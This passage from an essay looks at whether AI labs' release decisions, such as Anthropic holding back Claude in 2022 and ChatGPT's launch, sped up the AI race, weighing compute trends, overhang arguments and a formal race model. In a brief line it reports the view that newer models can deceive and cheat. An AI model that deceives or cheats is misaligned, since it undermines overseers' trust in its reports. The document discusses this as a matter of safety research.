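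A bigger problem with the argument is that a signal needs someone to receive it. Anthropic explained its restraint to the public in March 2023, the month it released Claude. There is no sign that it had told any competitor in the autumn of 2022, when restraint might have influenced one. A rival that heard about Claude then would have learned that Anthropic had a chatbot, but would have had no way of knowing that Anthropic meant to hold it back. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner themselves make the general point that signals are noisy and that senders have to think about whether, how and through which channels to reveal something.

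The delay did impress other audiences. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety took it as proof that Anthropic put safety above money, and found Amodei more credible than Altman when both men warned about AI. This must have helped with hiring, and it can't have hurt with the more safety-minded investors. To that extent Anthropic regained some of what it gave up by waiting, which makes the delay weaker evidence of self-denial than *Decoding Intentions* takes it to be. *Decoding Intentions* argues that Anthropic wanted to promote norms for the whole industry, not to gain a larger market share later. Nothing contradicts that reading of the motive, but the norm didn't take hold. Google, the other company with a comparable unreleased chatbot, was rushing to release it within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

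### The quarrel on OpenAI's board

*Decoding Intentions* would have had few readers if Toner hadn't also been on OpenAI's board. Altman met with her about it. According to Futurism, he reprimanded her in an email that the *New York Times* saw and wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a *New Yorker* report that Altman then played board members off against one another to get Toner removed. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman instead. He returned within five days, after staff threatened to leave en masse, and Toner resigned.

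Toner rejects the view that this was a battle between people who wanted to slow down and people who wanted to race. Robison (2023) quotes her as saying that the board was not motivated by a desire to slow OpenAI's work. In an interview the following May, reported by Fortune (2024), she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), thought Altman was using the paper as a pretext for removing her. The board had been unable to agree on new members, and without Toner, Altman would have had a temporary majority to appoint them.

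If Gwern is right, the episode has little to do with release policy. It does suggest that comparisons between companies' release decisions can bother executives, at least while a regulator is watching, because a chief executive thought a few paragraphs in a think-tank report were reason enough to rebuke a director. Public praise for a cautious company may therefore put a little pressure on other companies, even when the caution itself had no effect on them.

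### Whether news of Claude hurried ChatGPT

The costly-signal argument faced a more serious problem in June 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reported that in late 2022 OpenAI heard about Anthropic's work on a chatbot. According to four people familiar with the matter, Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. On this account, Claude influenced a competitor before Anthropic had released or even announced it, and the effect was the opposite of what Anthropic wanted.

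OpenAI could plausibly have found out about Anthropic's chatbot. Amodei and six senior colleagues had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and seven more employees soon followed, so people at the two companies knew one another. Anthropic had also published research in 2022 on training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback. It was never much of a secret that Anthropic had a chatbot, though outsiders may not have known how good it was.

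The claim that OpenAI hurried is about as certain as anonymous sources can make it. In early 2023, Roose's sources inside the company described the two-week rush, and Reuters found the same thing more than three years later. The two accounts agree closely on timing, though some of the same people may have talked to both.

There is also strong evidence, some of it in writing, that competition was a reason. Willison (2026) reproduces an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which came to light in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Altman wanted a model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on people's own computers, and he wanted to release it "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI. So two months before ChatGPT, OpenAI was already thinking about getting ahead of other companies, and Anthropic wasn't the only competitor it had in mind.

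In the same email, Altman wrote that such a release would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Amodei feared the opposite, that a release would draw in more competitors, and investors' behaviour after ChatGPT mostly supported his view. Altman's plan also shows that worry about a rival doesn't always lead a company to release a model, since OpenAI published no language model's weights for almost three years after he wrote the email.

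The evidence that Claude influenced the decision is thinner. Roose's sources spoke of rival companies in general, whereas Reuters reports that Anthropic was the trigger. Reuters had four sources, a respectable number, but they were recalling events from more than three years earlier, at a time when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and their feud had become news. People at either company might also like an account in which the boom began with their two companies. The claim is plausible, and probably true in the weak sense that Claude was one of the things OpenAI worried about. Establishing more would require an email or a memo from November 2022.

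There is no good evidence that ChatGPT would not have existed without Claude. OpenAI already had chatbots planned for early 2023, so if news of Claude had any effect, it was on the release date and the choice of model.

### What the delay can have gained

People sometimes treat the leak as a refutation of Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months. It isn't one. Amodei is comparing what happened with a world in which Anthropic launched Claude as soon as it could. The leak matters to a different comparison, with a world in which OpenAI never heard about Claude. Taking both Amodei and Reuters at their word, the possibilities look like this:

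| What Anthropic does | When a chatbot first draws a mass audience |
|---|---|
| Releases Claude as soon as it is ready | Between spring and late August 2022, *if* people take to it |
| Holds Claude back, and OpenAI hears of it (what happened) | 30 November 2022 |
| Holds Claude back, and OpenAI hears nothing | Early 2023, alongside GPT-4 |
| Never trains Claude | Early 2023, alongside GPT-4 |

Based on these dates, holding Claude back delayed the race by three to eight months compared with releasing it. Training Claude and failing to keep it quiet still sped the race up by one to three and a half months compared with never having built it. A critic who thinks Anthropic should not have been training frontier models at all can therefore accept everything Amodei says about the delay and still conclude that the company sped up the race slightly.

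The first row is the least certain, and Amodei was right to say "probably." Claude was a similar product to ChatGPT, and Perrigo writes that the team working on it was in awe of what it had made. But competitors reacted to ChatGPT because of its enormous audience. A chatbot from a little-known startup, with limited computing power to serve many users, could easily have gone as unnoticed as the other language models of 2022. In that case, holding Claude back gained nothing, because releasing it would not have started a race.

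OpenAI was also close behind with GPT-4, as was Google with LaMDA. Amodei acknowledged on the podcast that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. With so many systems finished or nearly finished, one company could delay the first popular launch only until another decided to release its own.

Amodei has compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. He argues that the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that hold back. The comparison may be slightly too pessimistic for November 2022. In a true prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI would have rushed even if it had been certain that Anthropic would wait, but the executives in Roose's account were worried that a rival wouldn't wait. A believable promise from Anthropic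 that autumn might have calmed them, though given OpenAI's existing plans, it would have delayed OpenAI by a few months at most.

Anthropic used the extra time for internal safety testing and research, but legislators and outside researchers couldn't use it because they didn't know about it. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and by July 2023 Amodei was testifying before the Senate. If a launch starts both the race and the public's preparation for it, a secret delay postpones both, and only the company with the model gets a head start.

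### From second-best models to the frontier

In the year after Claude's release, many people in AI safety believed that Anthropic had turned the 2022 decision into a general policy of building frontier models to study them but selling only models no better than those others already sold. The first two public versions of Claude fit that pattern. The belief rested on the March 2023 remark about the gap to the public state of the art, and on private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder and early Anthropic investor, reported that Amodei had told him the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier".

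In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable model on the market. An argument followed on AI safety forums, including in *Anthropic AI made the right call*. Critics felt that Anthropic had broken its word, or at least had let people believe something convenient. Defenders answered that nobody could quote the staff who had supposedly given this impression, and that the company had kept its published deployment commitments. Some added that no startup could raise billions of dollars while promising never to sell a better product than its main competitor.

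Both sides have a point, and much depends on what "meaningfully" means. When Claude 3 came out, GPT-4 had been on sale for a year, and OpenAI had finished training it well before that, so other laboratories could learn little about what was possible from a model that beat it by a modest margin. By that standard, Claude 3 broke no promise. But if the policy was to let others go first, as the person who spoke with Amodei in October 2022 understood it, Claude 3 ended it. Anthropic had meanwhile benefited from the trust of people who believed in the policy, without making a commitment that anyone could hold it to, which *Decoding Intentions* calls tying one's hands.

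In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic publicly pledged not to go beyond certain levels of capability until it had adequate safety measures. Holding back would now depend on how dangerous its own model was, rather than on what competitors had released, as it had in 2022. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, told Perrigo that such voluntary processes "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

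In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central commitment, which The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* describes as a pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place. The article reports that the new version commits the company only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that with AI advancing so fast, unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

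Strait's worry had partly come true, although Kaplan's reason was competition rather than profit, and the two are hard to separate in a company that must raise money to keep competing. His reason also resembles the one from 2022, when Anthropic waited because nobody else had launched, then stopped waiting once OpenAI did. In 2026 it would no longer promise to wait, because others were not waiting. A company can hold this position sincerely, but if every developer's restraint depends on the others', the least patient one sets the pace, which is roughly what happened with ChatGPT.

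Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, included the change in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic in October 2026. Another item was the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is nearly the opposite of what people had once believed its policy was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's long reply. Amodei defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the comment about second place better, but stood by the idea behind it. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which it raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible. Amodei wrote that this works far better for a company at the frontier.

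He also listed nine of his own decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. One was to withhold its Claude Mythos models from general release for four months in 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were expensive, but suspects that in several cases Anthropic had less choice than the list implies. Still, the Mythos delay suggests that Anthropic continued to care about restraint after 2022. It now holds models back because of what people could do with them, and says less about the example a launch sets for its rivals.

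In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) describes three stages in Anthropic's change of policy. In Zarkesh's account, the company at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing ahead, toward AI systems that improve themselves, as desirable. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until late summer 2026 and so could have seen only the later part of this first-hand, but the earlier part agrees with Anthropic's 2023 statement, which described a balance between speeding up dangerous technology and falling too far behind to do useful safety research.

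In the letter, Zarkesh accepts that the founders were sincere and credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including giving outside evaluators a place inside the company and postponing its next large training run. Zarkesh objects to the company's reasoning. If you believe your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and almost any safety measure that risks the lead starts to look irresponsible. You also have a reason to keep thinking badly of your competitors, because the more decent they seem, the weaker your case for racing them. Zarkesh concludes that Anthropic has sped up the race considerably by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese companies models to learn from, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google.

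Amodei concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published the same month as the letter. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and admits to many mistakes in handling it, but thinks the record vindicates the strategy overall. He and Zarkesh agree that being ahead speeds up the field, but disagree about whether the influence that comes with a lead is worth that acceleration. Neither quantifies the influence or the acceleration.

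Amodei describes how Anthropic influences other companies through hiring. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since companies compete fiercely for researchers, but it depends more on being an attractive employer than on having the best model. Anthropic's clearest success in changing its competitors' behaviour, the spread of policies like its scaling policy, began in 2023, while OpenAI still had the stronger public model. Amodei grants in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that is behind. If it works nearly as well for such a company, Anthropic could have kept much of its influence while doing less to speed up everyone else.

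## How much time a release costs or a delay gains

Rivals reacted to ChatGPT, R1 and Gemini 3, but a reaction accelerates the race only if it makes some capability arrive earlier. Bard did not do this, because it ran on an existing model. Extra spending may not do it either. A company can outbid another developer for scarce chips, which speeds up one and slows down the other. It can also spend money this year that it had planned to spend next year, which puts it ahead of schedule only temporarily.

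Measuring how much a release sped up AI development means comparing the date a capability arrived with the date it would have arrived without the release. The second date is an estimate that depends on what one assumes would have happened instead. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot alongside GPT-4, fifteen weeks later. If that chatbot had drawn as much attention, Google's code red and investors' enthusiasm would also have come fifteen weeks later. ChatGPT would then have brought later models forward by at most fifteen weeks, and by less if research would have been delayed by less than the launch. Someone who assumes that no company would have launched a popular chatbot for years will attribute most of the boom to ChatGPT. Disagreements about its effect are often about what would have happened without it, rather than what happened in 2023.

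The answer also depends on which developer's progress is measured. A release can help the fifth-best developer catch up with the second-best without speeding up the frontier. This makes the race closer but does not make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

### The forecasts OpenAI commissioned before GPT-4

According to the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters before the launch to predict how changes to its timing, publicity and method of commercialization would affect "concrete indicators" of "acceleration risk". Their expertise was in forecasting, based on their track records in forecasting competitions, according to a footnote. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, or if it publicized GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3.

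OpenAI did not wait another six months. It had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions, partly because of acceleration risk, according to the system card. OpenAI also said recent launches had taught it that a quiet announcement can achieve little when a capability is new and easy to use. It didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description well.

The forecast counted against OpenAI's own timetable, which is some reason to believe that the company reported it honestly. But the system card omits nearly everything a reader would need to use the forecast: the questions, the indicators, the number of forecasters, their probabilities and the size of the effect they expected. "Reduce acceleration" could therefore mean two days or five months. Some of the indicators may not have concerned dates, since OpenAI's definition of acceleration risk includes falling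 safety standards and bad norms.

Nobody can check the forecast now, because a question about what would follow a six-month delay has no answer if the delay never happens. Forecasters build their track records on questions that do get answered. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates. The exercise is evidence that well-calibrated outsiders thought the launch date mattered, but it can't help anyone decide whether the effect was large enough to be meaningful.

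The system card reports a separate evaluation of GPT-4's effect on international stability. OpenAI concluded that the most likely effect was greater demand for competing products in other countries. It also listed factors that can speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, and scientists passing on practical know-how.

### Compute and capability before and after ChatGPT

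If ChatGPT's release in November 2022 greatly sped up AI, progress should have been visibly faster afterwards. The best data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (the number of computing operations used to train them) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. An older Epoch AI analysis, with data up to May 2024, also found growth of about fivefold a year for the largest language models since mid-2020, but it could not rule out that compute growth across AI as a whole had sped up.

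A single trend line for the size of training runs extends from more than two years before ChatGPT to four years after it, which makes a very large effect unlikely. If the launch had brought training runs forward by a full year, they would have jumped to five times their expected size and stayed there, and someone would have noticed. Smaller effects could easily go undetected. With fivefold annual growth, an acceleration of sixteen weeks makes the runs on any given date 1.6 times as large, and four weeks makes them 13 per cent larger. The uncertainty about a single year's growth already spans a factor of 1.5.

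Even perfectly steady exponential growth wouldn't prove that launches don't matter, because growth might have slowed without them. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. A company whose largest expense grows that fast soon runs out of money unless customers or investors agree to pay, and ChatGPT's success helped persuade them. Steady growth may depend on a similar success every few years.

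Chip sales look less steady. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, a surge Epoch AI connects with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year. If it had grown only 2.5-fold in 2023 as well, it would have ended the year at less than half its actual level and taken about eleven more months to reach it. That is a large gap, but ChatGPT doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-4 came out that spring and Nvidia was selling a much better chip, the H100. The data also don't go back far enough to show what growth was normal before ChatGPT's launch, since Epoch AI's estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for other designers.

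Having more chips in the world doesn't necessarily lead to larger frontier models, either. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the increase in chips went to other companies, which may be why the trend in frontier training runs shows no matching increase.

Epoch AI measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus, the best model of early 2024, scores 126.5. The top score therefore hardly moved in the year after GPT-4's launch, when the race was supposedly at its most frantic.

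AI progress sped up in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on each of four measures of capability, checking how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Progress sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described these best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a programming test that allows few attempts and no outside tools. The other three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where models are easier to train because companies can check answers automatically, so progress in other areas may have sped up less.

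A more recent acceleration came even longer after ChatGPT's release. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss a graph from OpenAI's chief scientist that shows how well models predict text after the first stage of training. They see a remarkable speed-up over roughly the past year.

Launches may have helped speed up progress alongside new methods, because a delayed effect of ChatGPT would have appeared around 2024. Money raised in 2023 paid for some of the chips and researchers that developers were using in 2024, and a very large data centre takes about two years to build. The index also can't show what happened when ChatGPT launched at the end of 2022. Epoch AI has extended it back to December 2021 but warns that the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so it is hardly possible to compare capability before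 and after the launch.

### From money to months

Since the trends can't reveal an effect of a few weeks or months, one can instead estimate how much extra money a launch brings in and work out how much time that money saves. Suppose the budget for the largest training run is *B* today and grows *g*-fold a year, and that some milestone needs a budget of *M*. The milestone arrives after

*T* = ln(*M*/*B*) / ln *g* years.

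If a launch doubles the budget *B* at once and growth then continues as before, the milestone arrives ln 2 / ln *g* years earlier, or half a year earlier when *g* is 4. This is the time the budget would have taken to double anyway, so the starting budget and the price of the milestone don't affect it. The same boost would save a year in a field where budgets only double annually, because a doubling saves less time when budgets are already growing faster.

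Much depends on what happens to spending after the jump. Take a budget of $100 million that normally grows fourfold a year, a first milestone that costs $400 million, and a second that costs $6.4 billion:

| Effect of the launch on budgets | First milestone | Second milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | month 12 | month 36 |
| They double and stay at twice the old path | month 6 | month 30 |
| They double for a year, then return to the old path | month 6 | month 36 |
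| They double for a year, then fall to half the old path | month 6 | month 42 |
| They grow fivefold a year from now on, with no jump | month 10 | month 31 |

A lasting rise brings every later milestone forward by the same six months. If the rise fades, only the early milestone moves. If companies have spent money from later budgets and must then cut back, the early milestone comes sooner and the later one is delayed, which may be worthwhile if the later one is the dangerous one. Faster growth has little effect at first, but the effect keeps increasing.

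This calculation leaves out some factors that would shrink the gain. A developer that doubles its budget during a chip shortage doesn't get twice as many chips. Better methods also make models more capable without extra money. If those methods tripled the value of each dollar every year, total progress would be twelvefold a year, and doubling the budget would save a little over three months.

ChatGPT didn't immediately double everyone's budget, so its effect on dates was probably smaller than in these examples. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023), Christiano defended his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the preference training that made ChatGPT presentable, against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. In the comments, a critic named Oliver argued that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment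 in making AI more capable. Christiano thought this unreasonable. He argued that ChatGPT made such an impression because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He suggested asking instead how much investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long.

They disagreed less than they had thought. Oliver was counting total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was a rise of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that such a rise would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. The formula gives a similar result. With training costs growing 3.5-fold a year, a lasting rise of 2 to 5 per cent saves between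 0.8 and 2 weeks. Allowing for other effects, Christiano put the total delay from not releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

Oliver's estimate was eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and so would bring AGI forward three to five times as much. By the same formula, that accounts for two to nine weeks. The rest has to come from his other reason, a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. His upper figure is slightly longer than the fifteen weeks between ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it also requires that GPT-4 would not have alerted people as thoroughly.

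Another commenter thought Oliver's investment total was much too high, and guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion in 2023. Against that total, $10 billion is a rise of 20 per cent and saves seven or eight weeks. The estimate depends heavily on which spending one counts. These are guesses in a comment thread, but they are more explicit than anything OpenAI published, and they suggest an effect of weeks or a few months. A critic of the launch would have to argue that those weeks were valuable, or that the race did harm in some way other than by speeding up AI development.

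### Whether the time comes back

Defenders of early release often reply that delay only builds up an overhang, so that the lost progress returns later in a sudden jump.

Christiano argues that if developers avoid making models useful, the public and investors will underestimate them for longer. Spending then grows more slowly at first, but very fast once people see their mistake, because it starts from a lower level and has more room to rise. He would much rather the first training runs for AI that transforms the world cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since a field that already spends heavily can't multiply its spending as quickly. He also expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, so he thinks a delay that lengthens the early years and shortens the late ones is a bad trade. He concludes that these effects cancel most, but not all,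 of the benefit of slowing down.

He was writing about research on human feedback, but his argument fits ChatGPT better than most examples because the public knew much less than developers about what models could already do. If a similar chatbot had become popular a year earlier, the public would have had less to catch up on, and the shock might have been milder.

Investors can save money during a delay and spend it later, but nobody stockpiles AI chips for them to buy. Manufacturers build chips to fill customers' orders, and data centres take years to build. A company that recognises AI's potential six months late also places its orders late, and it will need time to catch up even with unlimited money. Some of the delay should therefore remain, especially when chips are the bottleneck.

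A pause could also gain more time than its own length if investment doesn't return when it ends. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment in AI depends on momentum and market sentiment, that a pause would probably end the boom, and that restarting it would be difficult. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips. wolajacy presents this as a reason not to pause, because they think never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of catastrophe. Someone who wants more time could take the same argument as a reason to pause.

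Whether investors would keep their money ready during a pause probably depends on why the spending stopped. They have a reason to if they expect the pause to end on a known date, but not if they have lost confidence.

The effect of a delay also depends on whether a company holds back a model's release or slows its training. If it keeps a model private but goes on training better ones, the gap between the models that exist and those people know about grows every month, and so does the eventual surprise. If it trains more slowly, the surprise will be smaller, though methods may still improve and chips may sit idle. The overhang argument is therefore stronger against secrecy than against slower development.

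Some effects of a launch would remain even if AI development later returned to its original schedule. Oliver worried at least as much about ChatGPT drawing in new competitors as about the lost weeks, and a company that enters because of a launch doesn't leave when spending slows. He expected regulation to be much harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to the race. Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* replied that very large companies sometimes welcome rules they can afford and smaller competitors can't.

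The chip data fit at most a partial version of the overhang argument. Sales growth slowed after the surge of 2023, as it would if companies had bought chips early. But sales kept rising from their new level, and without a record of normal growth before ChatGPT, nobody can tell how much of the surge came from purchases that companies would otherwise have made later.

### Early months and late months

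Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that months of delay differ greatly in value, whereas this section has so far counted them equally. In his view, slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive and cheat much, so studying them to solve the problems of later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he writes, are a gold mine for such research, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

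Christiano had hoped to test more ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, on a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He admitted that his estimate of how large a model these methods needed was off by a factor of about 100. He also wrote that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no major harm, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was happening per week in 2018.

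Amodei's argument counts against his own decision to hold Claude back in 2022. He believes the delay probably gained the world a few months, but if slowing down made little sense in 2023, it should have made even less sense a year earlier, when models were weaker. Anthropic said it used the time for safety research on Claude, so it evidently thought there was something to learn. Amodei could answer that he feared a race would make companies careless for years, which is a different harm from losing a few months of research.

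Delaying everything by three months in 2022 also delays dangerous AI by three months, but it helps safety research less than a later delay would, because researchers spend the extra time with weaker models. Suppose AI spends two years at a stage where models are too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them, and then one year at a stage where they are strong enough to study but not yet dangerous. A three-month delay at the start makes the weak stage 27 months long and leaves the strong stage at 12. If companies then catch up, the strong stage gets shorter, and the delay has done harm.

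Some work needs only time, however capable the models are. Three more months would help a legislature that takes four years to write, pass and enforce a law, or a university that trains safety researchers, whenever those months came. Amodei also gives public deliberation as a reason to slow down now, and that reason would have applied in 2023 too. It applies less to the months before ChatGPT, when the public had little to deliberate about.

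### Six weeks in 2026

By November 2026, Amodei was trying to gain time late in the AI race. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

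Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues during the delay, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Even so, the gain seems to be only about a twentieth of the delay, presumably because researchers keep finding better methods with the models they already have and apply them when training starts.

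Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over OpenAI by delaying a release six weeks, yet hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system. So what a company gives up by delaying is a poor measure of the time the world gains.

The same model gives much larger effects for a rule that companies must wait before using each new model for their own AI research. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January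 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because every model helps to build the next. It is still well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

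None of these estimates concerns a public release. But if AI increasingly speeds up AI research, much of the time to be gained lies in how companies use their models internally. Withholding a model from the public doesn't change that use, so it can gain time only by changing how rivals and investors react. Those reactions probably shift AI timelines by less than they did in 2022. If progress became sixteenfold a year, doubling a rival's budget would save it three months instead of six. But time is more useful now because there are models worth studying, so losing two weeks to a launch in 2026 could do more harm than losing two months to one in 2022.

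## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

A release can do harm without making any capability arrive sooner, if it makes developers less careful. Google planned to accept more risk after ChatGPT, but outsiders can't tell how much more it took, and nobody can know what would have happened without the launch. Theorists have studied the problem with models of races in which each competitor decides how careful to be. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), danger grows as teams learn more about their rivals' capabilities, and even about their own. If that holds for real companies, announcing an AI system could make a race more dangerous even if nobody outside the company can use it.

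### A race in which teams can skip precautions

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with all values equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

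Dropping all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score, so *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking slightly more risk, but if it is 10, even a team that skips every precaution will rarely overtake a more able one.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams don't care who succeeds when enmity is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1. The model assumes that teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

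Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can draw level only by going down to *s* − *d*. Winning that way gives it an expected payoff of *s* − *d*, whereas letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to compete as long as

*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

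The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is *d*/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 0.8. If it tried a level of 0.5, the other team would overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.3, because a chance of success of almost 30 per cent is better than the zero payoff from losing. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a level of 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 0.6. The other team would have to go down to 0.2 to win, and would gain nothing by doing so because its expected payoff from losing is already 0.2.

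The weaker team never wins, but the threat of being overtaken makes the leader reckless. If enmity stayed at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 would eliminate the danger. But two equally capable teams take no precautions, even if they dislike each other only slightly.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare this public information with two other conditions. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability. When there are two teams, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), so weaker teams take more risk. Under no information, teams don't know even their own capability, and each of two teams expects to win half the time. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the risk also rises by *x* in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain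 and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(2*e*).

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
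| Five teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is clearly safest, but no release policy can produce it, because a company learns what its own model can do by training and testing it. An announcement or release moves competitors from private towards public information. In the table, that change raises the risk in three rows, lowers it in one and makes no difference in another. The headline result therefore applies less strongly to releases than it sounds. Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be safer when enmity and *μ* are both low.

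Public information is dangerous when the top two teams turn out to be close. Under private information a reckless winner is possible only if all the teams are weak, which becomes unlikely much faster as *μ* rises. But under private information a team that is comfortably ahead doesn't know it and so takes unnecessary risks, which matters when *μ* is low.

### Races that a small lead doesn't settle

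It is hard to believe that two equal teams with a mild dislike of each other would abandon every precaution. They do so in the model because the highest score always wins, so the smallest cut in safety can decide everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model, limit it to two states and add luck. A state whose score is ahead by *g* wins with probability

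1 / (1 + exp(−*mg*)),

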